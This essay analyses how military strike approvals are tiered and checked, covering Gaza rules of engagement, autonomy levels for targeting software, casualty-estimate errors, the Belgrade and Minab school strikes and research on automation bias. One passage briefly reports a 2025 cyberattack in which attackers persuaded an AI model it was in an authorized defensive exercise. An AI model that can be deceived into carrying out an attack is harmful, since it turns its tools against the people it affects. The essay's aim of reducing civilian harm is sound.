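The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets. There is therefore little dispute that the rules changed, but there is disagreement about whether the change was justified.

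The army can defend its allowance for civilian harm much more easily when the target is a commander than when the target is a junior fighter. The law forbids only civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no treaty sets the limit at 20 civilians or at zero. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people and taken more than 250 hostages, so destroying its forces may have become more valuable than in earlier wars. But the reporters wrote, in a passage quoted by Political Wire, that many of the new targets "had lower military significance". With thousands of junior fighters on the list, an allowance of 20 civilians for each one permits enormous total harm even if no strike exceeds the limit.

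A limit on each strike does not cap the total number of civilians endangered. According to the news site Common Dreams, a second order, on 8 October, did set a total, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Twenty-five strikes endangering 20 civilians each would reach that limit. The site also reports that for some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, the figure for a single strike rose above 100.

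Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites 136 strikes documented by Airwars, each of which killed at least 15 people, as evidence of the policy's effect. A death count cannot show how many deaths the approving officers expected, or how many of these strikes an older rule would have stopped. Still, officers who had to ask a general's permission each time would probably have approved fewer strikes.

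The public learned of the order more than 14 months after the military issued it. The leadership that ran the campaign had also set the campaign's limit, and nobody outside that leadership had to agree to the change.

### Tiers by degree of machine autonomy

None of these tiers depends on whether a person or software proposed the target, but *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes tiers that do. Annett and Giordano are the two National Defense University researchers behind Synthesized Command and Control, and their proposal is not university policy.

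| Level | What the software does | Where the human stands | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Decides, partly relying on the software | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watches and can intervene | Intervene at fixed points, in compulsory reviews |
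| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Authorizes in advance, through the design | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High | Directs itself in complex environments | Absent at the moment of action | Test before use and set limits in doctrine |

The platform in the shed case ranks options, so it belongs at level 2. The commander, or somebody she relies on, would have had to ask how the model identifies a missile transporter and what assumptions about the database the ranking depends on. The tiered scheme improves on a single requirement of "human approval" because it describes the work that approval involves. Annett and Giordano also argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not only when autonomy increases. By that reasoning, a careless commander at level 2 may be more dangerous than a well-tested machine at level 4.

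The trigger for human review is much vaguer. The model requires human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", but the essay does not define any. The level of autonomy is adjustable, with more human involvement in high-risk missions and more autonomy, under safeguards, in time-sensitive ones. Many strikes are both high-risk and time-sensitive. If the missiles might leave the shed in ten minutes and there are apartments 48 metres away, the commander would have to slow down under the first rule and let the machine go faster under the second. A usable scheme has to specify which rule takes priority, and for an irreversible strike it should be the first.

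The earlier *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) is stricter. It gives more latitude to software that gathers and classifies data, but requires immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging a target. That is hard to reconcile with level 4, where the machine selects and acts while the human's authority lies in the design. The five levels may only describe what systems do, with the older rule still limiting what they may do to people, but the later essay doesn't make this clear.

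The 2025 version is also clearer about who sets the limits. Designers write the underlying logic, operational commanders define the mission and its ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field can override or halt the system. In the shed case, the commander would be responsible for the boundaries, but she could still set them badly if the designers did not explain what the software does.

### Tiers by stakes and reversibility

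In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, a researcher on the governance of autonomous systems, proposes basing authorization on the action rather than the machine. A system would be allowed to act on its own when the stakes are low and the step is reversible, such as collecting more sensor data or repositioning. A strike that risks irreversible harm would need a human's affirmative authorization. The operator would see only four outcomes: the system acts, hands the decision to a human, holds, or aborts.

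Three things trigger the move to a human: the target itself, since the same action requires more authority near protected civilian buildings; a drop in the system's confidence in its inputs; and a mismatch between the action it proposes and its own assessment. If the human does not answer within a fixed time, the request lapses and the system aborts. Oktenli would enforce this rule with a mechanism outside the AI, preferably anchored in hardware. His reason is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. An enemy could not disable the external mechanism by deceiving the model, because the model does not control it.

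This is the best of the four principles for irreversible action, because its trigger is irreversibility, which is what makes a mistake so serious. Oktenli partly identifies a weakness in it. He warns that harmless steps can add up to serious harm that a check on each step alone will miss, yet his own tiers classify steps one at a time. Under them, because repositioning is reversible, software could send the only free drone to another coast without anybody's permission, and the commander would lose her chance to watch the shed before the convoy passes.

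A better rule would also count a step as high-stakes if it removes the last way to check a target. This is harder to program than a list of permitted actions, because the system would need to track which pending decisions depend on the drone. But a rough version is feasible. Software could require a person's approval before moving a sensor away from any area with a pending strike.

Oktenli wants the commander's authority built into the system, and expects a program office to require the mechanism and a test range to try it out. But he leaves open who decides what counts as low stakes. Someone has to write the table that assigns a fishing shed to a category. If the table takes its categories from the military database, it will again list the shed as a missile store. The strike would still go to a human, and she would approve the same card.

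### When software supplies the estimate that selects the tier

American analysts can fill in the casualty worksheet by hand or with software. One such program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, incorporated an older estimation algorithm and automated more of the process, according to Defense Daily. In Gaza, the Israeli military assessed the risk to civilians with what the December 2024 report called a "crude statistical model", according to a Reuters article carried by Nukta. In such cases, the software's estimate helps determine who must review the strike.

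Underestimating casualties is more dangerous than overestimating them. Suppose the cut-off is 5. If the software estimates 8 casualties for a strike that would cause 2, the case goes to a senior commander, whose staff may find the mistake. If it estimates 4 for a strike that would cause 12, the case stays with a junior officer who has a long list of cases. The scheme therefore sends the strikes that most need a second look to the people with the least time for it. A review of the cases that reached the senior commander would find overestimates but miss the underestimates that stayed below the cut-off, and might conclude that the software is too cautious.

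Automated planning makes this worse. A weaponeer might try three combinations of warhead, fuse and hour to get a strike under the cut-off, whereas software can try 200. Finding plans that are safer is a large benefit, but some plans only look safer because their estimates happen to be too low. The more plans the software tries, the more likely it is that one of these underestimates falls below the cut-off. Human analysts also have some freedom, since they can base the circle on the nearest building or on the weakest one, and using the weakest tends to give a higher estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask them to be consistent and to record their assumptions, and a commander could demand the same of a program.

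The obvious way to test casualty estimates is to compare them with actual casualties. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises the Dutch group PAX, told Defense Daily that he had not seen the Pentagon do this in more than 20 years. For Iraq in 2003, his team used old census figures. A Pentagon spokesman replied that civilians die for many reasons, so statistics on the effect of one tool are generally not practical. That may make it hard to measure whether a tool saves lives, but it is a weak reason not to check whether its estimates are accurate. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, called such statistics practical and necessary, given the differences between predicted and actual harm. Commanders could benefit too, because if the model proved to overestimate casualties, they could approve strikes that its estimates now discourage.

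Until such comparisons exist, a single estimate is a poor basis for deciding who must approve a strike. A force could choose the tier by the high end of the plausible range, so that an estimate of "5, possibly 15" goes to the tier for 15. It could also send a random sample of the strikes below the cut-off to the senior commander's staff, who would otherwise never see the underestimates among them. Finally, it could set a minimum tier for certain cases, whatever the estimate. A rule that sends any target with a database entry more than a year old one level up would have covered the shed.

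## Whether each tier is an independent check: the Minab school strike

A tier adds protection only if it can catch errors that the earlier tiers missed. Sending the shed's card to a more senior officer would help only if he checked something besides the card. If he opened the same database, he would find the same six-year-old entry and approve the same strike.

Two reviewers are statistically independent if the second is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. This depends less on whom they report to than on what they consult. The targeteer and the lawyer in the shed case had different training and probably different superiors, but both relied on the same database entry, so neither caught the error in it. A single fault that makes several checks fail is called a common-cause error.

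### Three reviewers and twenty wrong targets

Suppose a headquarters proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and three reviewers check every one. Each reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given error with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. On average, 0.02 of the 20 wrong targets remain, so the headquarters would hit about one wrong target in every 50 such campaigns.

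Now suppose that 10 of the 20 errors are in a database that all three reviewers trust, so nobody catches them. The reviewers still catch nearly all the others, which leaves 10 + 10 × 0.001 = 10.01 wrong targets. About 50 percent of the errors get through instead of 0.1 percent.

| Errors in the shared database | Wrong targets left after one reviewer | After three | After six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
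| 1 of 20 | 2.9 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 of 20 | 11.0 | 10.01 | 10.00 |

If one error in 20 is shared, meaning that all three reviewers miss it, they miss about 50 times as many errors as multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. Adding reviewers who use the same source hardly helps. With ten shared errors, three additional careful reviewers of the same database remove only 0.01 wrong targets on average. A rather careless reviewer who misses 40 percent of all errors but uses a different source would cut the number of wrong targets from ten to four.

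The commander can't see the difference because she receives a card with three approvals either way. Assuming the reviewers never reject a correct target, she will conclude that about one approved target in 49,000 is wrong if she believes they are independent. With ten shared errors, the true figure is one in 99. By the earlier formula for how sure an approver has to be, a strike with a one in 49,000 chance of error is worth making unless a mistake would do more than 49,000 times as much harm as a success would do good. At one in 99, the limit is about 98 times, and the harm from striking a building full of children could exceed that.

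Testing the reviewers may not expose the problem either. If the headquarters plants mistakes on the cards, such as coordinates that don't match the database, the reviewers will catch 90 percent of them, but the test won't measure how often they catch mistakes in the database itself.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a House committee that July. The CIA had proposed the target. Its officers knew the street address of the headquarters but had no map that showed the building, so they estimated its position from house numbers on parallel streets,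 using a method meant for land navigation, and picked the wrong building.

Several later reviews should have caught this, but reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon mostly checked that the coordinates on the target sheet matched the database. The coordinates matched because the database entry came from the same faulty work. The embassy had moved in 1996, and none of the databases used to validate targets had its new location.

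The second failure is the more instructive one. A list of protected sites is supposed to be a separate source, and a current one would have caught the CIA's mistake. An intelligence officer did doubt the location and telephoned colleagues about it, but nobody stopped the mission. Any diplomat posted to Belgrade could have supplied the embassy's address. (The Chinese government rejected the American explanation.)

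### How the Minab entry went out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

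Almost everything the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. There are also fewer independent accounts than articles. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* both summarize one Bloomberg investigation, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes a CNN report that Straight Arrow News also relies on. A mistake in either original would also appear in the articles based on it.

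The accounts agree on how the error began. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building as part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. A commercial image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, play markings on the ground and brightly painted walls. But the American targeting database still classified the site as a Guard facility in 2026. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Other early reports were less clear about how the building was listed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) relates that one person told the *Washington Post* it was an approved target identified as a factory, and that another mentioned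 an arms depot nearby.

*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in 2019 a US intelligence analyst used a digital tool to remark on the change. The tool wasn't connected to the official database for developing targets, and the remark never reached commanders. The article adds that people reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. Nobody has said publicly what those reviewers looked at. If they checked the building against its existing entry, the extra reviews helped as little as the extra reviewers in the table.

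The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The age of the imagery probably doesn't fully explain the error. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the imagery was seven years old. A picture from 2019 should have shown the same pitch and painted walls as the commercial image from the year before. If so, someone could have recognized a school even in the old picture, and the more serious fault was that people trusted the label.

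### The checks between the database and the launch

The Pentagon's target-development platform flagged old records for fresh verification. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that three people told CNN senior commanders ignored these alerts. A flagged target needed a senior officer's approval to join the strike list, according to *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of the same story. Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency".

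This is close to the rule suggested for the shed, under which an old entry would send the target one level up. Such a rule seems to have existed in Minab and failed. The senior officer could see from the alert that the evidence was old, but it included no newer evidence. He could approve the target, drop it or order a fresh look, and the last two were unattractive in a campaign that was to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Escalation moves the decision to someone with more authority, who may know no more about the building than his subordinates.

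Analysts had not managed to update every record before the war. They refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed ones unverified, Aydogan writes. This made some sense, since a missile launcher's recorded position can be useless within hours. But fixed buildings are also the targets that can most safely wait, so planners could have left the unverified ones for later days. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the first strikes were supposed to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and that the Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. That is a good reason to strike the division's ships and missile batteries early, but a weaker one for striking a building whose record nobody had checked for years.

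The site then went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Staff were now preparing such lists in minutes, and some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who could not explain why those personnel expected this. People don't try to replace a check they wrongly believe they have, which makes it worse than a check they know is missing.

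This expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of the alerts. Both could be true if the people who relied on Maven never saw the alerts that senior commanders waived, but no one has publicly reported whether Maven displayed them.

Target vetting is optional under current American doctrine, according to The Decoder. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new war.

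According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers would normally also have looked at the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, common practice was to request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. This order is a weakness because the comparison is the check most likely to reveal a new wall, but reviewers request it only if they are already suspicious. A reviewer who sees only one picture, with a military label on it, has little reason to be suspicious.

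The no-strike list should have been another check on the strike. A former official quoted by TribLIVE said that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

### The civilian-harm review that nobody carried out

That office was part of a wider effort by the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which the Biden administration had expanded after a drone strike in Kabul, also based on a misidentification, killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and develop less risky ways to strike. About 200 people once did this work, and the Trump administration has eliminated around 90 percent of the mission, according to former personnel interviewed by *ProPublica* and cited by Straight Arrow News. Democratic members of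 Congress wrote in a letter published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026) that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had created to support the regional commands, shrank from more than 30 people to seven.

At Central Command, the team reportedly went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News adds that officials later refilled a few positions. The command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that only one person had the task but gave no other number.

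No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Investigators attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. The review had become routine but was never mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether it would have raised questions about the site. The arithmetic suggests that its absence mattered more than the absence of another intelligence review would have, because a team that starts from where civilians live, study and shop uses different information from one that starts from a list of enemy facilities.

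| Check | What it reportedly drew on | Could it have revealed the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Later reviews of the building | Not public | Unknown |
| Senior officer's approval of an old record | An alert about the record's age | Only if he ordered a fresh look |
| Preparation of the list in Maven | The outdated classification | Very unlikely |
| Look at the target 24 to 48 hours before | Satellite images, if the check took place | Yes, with an older image for comparison |
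| No-strike list | A separate list, reportedly out of date | Only if somebody had added the school |
| Civilian-harm review | Information about civilian life nearby | Quite possibly, but nobody did it |

### Whether to blame the people or the software

Albergotti blames people for the error. He says the compound was a fixed target that the United States had probably kept on file for years, so people put it on the list long before anyone used Maven for this war. He says analysts failed to notice changes in satellite images, and missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have prevented it and *Reuters* found the school in Iranian business listings. Just Security also notes that officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to be the source of the error.

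Palantir, which makes Maven, also denies that its software was at fault. It told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to rely on them in ways the contracts do not provide for.

These accounts are persuasive about where the error came from, but they don't settle why it went uncorrected. Albergotti wrote in March, before the officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave their accounts. Those officials agree that the data was wrong but also list overreliance on AI among the causes. Similarly, if a bank's software pays out on a forged cheque, the forger is to blame, but the bank will still want to know why its clerks thought the software checked signatures.

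Removing Maven might not have saved the school, because the old entry, the hurry and the missing civilian-harm review would all have remained. Even with four hours for the list instead of four minutes, staff would have caught the error only if they had looked outside the database. But with a slower process, the force would probably have struck fewer targets on the first day, and the school might not have been one of them. The software also seems to have given people a false belief about what somebody or something else was checking, which can lead people to defer to a machine even when they have no other reason to.

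Palantir has since added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some. This makes it less plausible that such a check was technically impossible in February. If the functions compare the target database with the tool in which the analyst left her remark, they might have caught the error at Minab. If they check only the target database, they will catch contradictions within it but miss any entry that is consistently wrong.

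### The unpublished investigation

On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had an Air Force general from outside the command lead the investigation, and the general submitted the results in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was nearing its end. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that he called it "complex" because, he said, the school was on an active cruise missile base. The satellite images of a fence and a separate entrance make that description of the school's location seem incomplete at best.

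The Pentagon has not published the report. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026) wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been named. President Trump has said nobody may ever be able to say what happened.

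The House version of the annual defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon decides when the report is complete, which weakens the deadline. Officials say the report has been nearly finished for months, but the department says publicly that the investigation is continuing.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a duty that Human Rights Watch (2026) traces to the customary laws of war. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day, in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes, specifically indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding. According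 to Zee News, a White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission's finding concerns a legal duty, so it does not show which of the reported failures inside the Pentagon mattered most.

The secrecy also affects future strikes. After a notable strike, analysts usually assess the damage in three phases, and the third reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two phases for Minab within a week, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. An American official told him that the outside investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

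Keeping the usual reviewers out was arguably reasonable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which normally handles the third phase, reportedly supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own mistake. But Cohen's sources also say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned in interviews, while American forces were still striking Iran. Other entries in the database could have had the same fault, and the officers choosing the next targets needed to know how to recognize it.

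### Sagan's objection to adding checks

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding another check, the natural response to a disaster like this, can make a system less safe. He examined whether more guards would make nuclear facilities more secure. Extra guards can share a weakness or bring in a new one, since any of them might be a thief. They can also grow careless because each expects the others to keep watch, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

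Carelessness alone would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of independent checks. One reviewer who misses 10 percent of errors lets through 2 of every 20 wrong targets. Three independent reviewers do worse only if each misses more than 46 percent, because 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is just under 0.1.

The objection is much stronger when the reviewers share a source. Suppose again that 10 of the 20 errors are in the database. A reviewer who knows she is the last check also searches public maps, and so catches six of those ten. She catches nine of the other ten, which leaves 4 + 1 = 5 wrong targets. If she has two colleagues, each of the three still reads the card carefully but leaves the map search to the others. All ten database errors then get through, along with an average of 0.01 of the other ten, for a total of 10.01. Three reviewers let through about twice as many errors as one because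 having colleagues led each of them to skip the only check that used a different source.

Something like this may have happened before Minab. Staff left it to Maven to detect stale data, and Palantir says this was never its job. The people who reviewed the building after 2019 may have assumed someone else maintained the database. This is conjecture until the Pentagon publishes what those people told its investigators.

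Overconfidence can also cancel out the gain from a good check. If a headquarters adds a reviewer who halves the share of errors that get through, then doubles the number of targets because it trusts the new process, it will hit as many wrong buildings as before. Sagan's argument implies that a headquarters should ask what everyone else will stop doing once it adds a tier, not that it should have only one reviewer.

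### Giving each tier a source of its own

The easiest new source to add is public information. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine, according to The Decoder. If such a check caught six of the ten database errors in the example and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 980 correct targets, analysts would have 49 + 6 = 55 cards to review. At 15 minutes each, the review would take one analyst just under 14 hours, or a team of five less than three hours. That delay is probably acceptable even in a war that begins with 1,000 strikes.

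Public maps have errors too, and an enemy could add a false school to one. A flag should therefore lead to a fresh look at the site instead of removing the target automatically. Reviewers should compare a recent image with an old one for every old entry, even when no one suspects an error.

Connecting the databases would have helped in Minab, but if MARS copies its entries from MIDB, any mistake in MIDB will appear in both, and the match will look like confirmation. It would be safer to pass on disagreements. The analyst's 2019 remark could have appeared on the target's card as an open objection that someone had to answer before the target could move to the next column.

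The waiver of old records also needs a stricter condition. A senior officer could still approve a target with an outdated entry, but only by citing evidence newer than the entry, such as last week's satellite image. Without such evidence, the strike would be delayed. Commanders will object that this gives up some surprise on the first day, and they may be right about a mobile launcher. Delay matters less for a building that has stood in the same place for a decade, because it will usually still be there on the third day.

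The civilian-harm team's independence depends on what its members see first. If they are asked to confirm a card labeled "Guard naval facility", they start from the same claim as everyone else. They could instead receive only the coordinates and the question "What is at this location?", and see the label after they have answered. A single adviser at each command can't check 1,000 targets this way, so the team needs enough people, as well as its own sources and the power to put a target on hold when its answer doesn't match the label.

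A force can also use an exercise to measure how independent its tiers are. It could put 20 false entries into a copy of the target database, give some of them recent dates, and send the resulting cards through every stage. If all the stages together catch hardly more of the false entries than the first reviewer does alone, the later reviewers are probably reading the same record as the first.

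## Why approvers defer to the machine

A reviewer with her own source of information helps only if she trusts it when it contradicts the software. Suppose an analyst sees two vehicles beside a shed and takes them for delivery trucks, then changes her mind when she notices that the software has labeled them "missile transporter." Her first judgment was correct, but the target board now shows the software's label with her confirmation.

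Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads people to act on wrong output, such as the wrong label (an error of commission), and to miss things because the machine did not flag them, as when nobody looks for fishermen because the card carries no warning (an error of omission). It differs from the narrowing of options described earlier because the commander still has the alternatives in front of her but gives the recommended one too much weight (War on the Rocks, 2026).

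### Justified trust, laziness and confirmation bias

Following the software is often sensible. Suppose an analyst and a vision model are distinguishing trucks from transporters, which are equally common. The analyst is right 80 percent of the time, the model is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 26 vehicles in 100, and the model will be right on about 18 of those and the analyst on about 8. If she has nothing else to go on, she will make the fewest mistakes by deferring to the model every time, so doing so isn't a bias.

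But an analyst who always gives way adds nothing, because the final answer is always the model's. The likelier answer may also be too uncertain to justify a strike. By the earlier formula, a strike needs a 90 percent chance of being right if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good. The chance of a transporter is 97 percent when both the analyst and the model identify one, but 18 in 26, or 69 percent, when the model identifies a transporter and she identifies a truck. Her disagreement is therefore useful even when she is probably wrong, and quietly changing her answer to match the model's hides it.

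Trust in a machine is justified to the extent that it matches the machine's reliability. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, describes appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. This is harder than trusting a good system and distrusting a bad one, because even a good system is sometimes wrong.

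Automation bias can affect conscientious reviewers as well as lazy ones, because nobody can attend to everything. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes, attributed both complacency about machines and uncritical acceptance of their advice to how people allocate attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations that they believed came from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

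Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, protects a person's first opinion, whereas automation bias can overturn it. If the analyst expected missiles and the label reads "missiles", both biases favor accepting the label, and an observer can't tell their effects apart. Researchers therefore look for cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to a wrong answer after seeing the machine's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

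### Random advice in a simulated drone war

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment on deference to a robot's judgment. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

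The robot's opinion was random. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children. Nobody told them during the task whether their answers were right.

In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory switched their answer in 58.3 percent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their answers after a disagreement were right 53.8 percent of the time. In the second, 423 people online switched in 67.3 percent of such rounds, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than random guessing. When the robot agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer.

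These switches include wrong first answers that random disagreement happened to correct. If the robot contradicted right and wrong answers equally often, the first experiment's figures imply that people abandoned about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. So they still had some ability to tell the two apart. (The same arithmetic gives 70 and 62 percent for the second experiment, which doesn't fit the paper's own finding that people there were also more likely to switch from wrong answers. The split is rough at best.)

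Participants seem to have switched because they thought the robot was better at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Switching was reasonable given that belief, but they were wrong to hold it without evidence. Self-doubt also played a part. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, while those who switched had rated theirs at about 49. Those who switched were no more confident afterward.

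The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. A target board needs no face or voice to have this effect. But neither experiment included a human adviser, so they cannot show that people defer more to machines than to a colleague who sounded equally sure.

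### How knowledge of AI changes reliance

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied advice from both AI and humans. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds with a partly hidden picture. They then received an opinion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

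People with the least background in AI changed their answers after seeing the algorithm's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Someone who has used a chatbot for a month may trust such systems more than either someone who has never tried one or an engineer who has watched them fail.

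The curve is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of bias than its name suggests. It counts every switch, including switches to the right answer, so a lower rate could mean better judgment or just more stubbornness. The top end also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. In these results, people did not simply prefer machines. An algorithm changed more minds than a human analyst when both were untested, but fewer when both were described as well tested.

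In a 2025 follow-up with future officers, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the statistical model estimates that cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. (The more striking figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent have a larger denominator, which appears to include the rounds with right advice.)

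The cadets also rightly paid attention to whether the adviser was well tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when it was and in 4.6 percent when it was not, and they cared little whether it was a person or a machine. The young members of the public hardly distinguished tested advisers from untested ones.

### Doctors, wrong suggestions and language models

The best evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They believed a new AI product had suggested how suspicious each mammogram was. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

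| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each gap is between results with right suggestions and results with wrong ones, so part of it comes from right suggestions helping. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced specialists judging images in their own field erred in more than half of cases. An imagery analyst reviewing a machine's label does much the same kind of work.

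Language models can help doctors and still mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 percent with a model's help. Helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one. But the physicians were much easier to persuade when the advice carried a supporting citation. They accepted correct advice 77 percent of the time with one and 34 percent without, and resisted wrong advice 35 percent of the time with one and 92 percent without. Physicians themselves judged whether the citations were supportive, so these figures may not show the effect of adding a citation to the same answer.

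A target summary could also include citations, but their sources may be out of date. A model might write that a shed stores missiles and cite a real database entry that supports the claim but is six years old.

### Whether the pair does better than the machine

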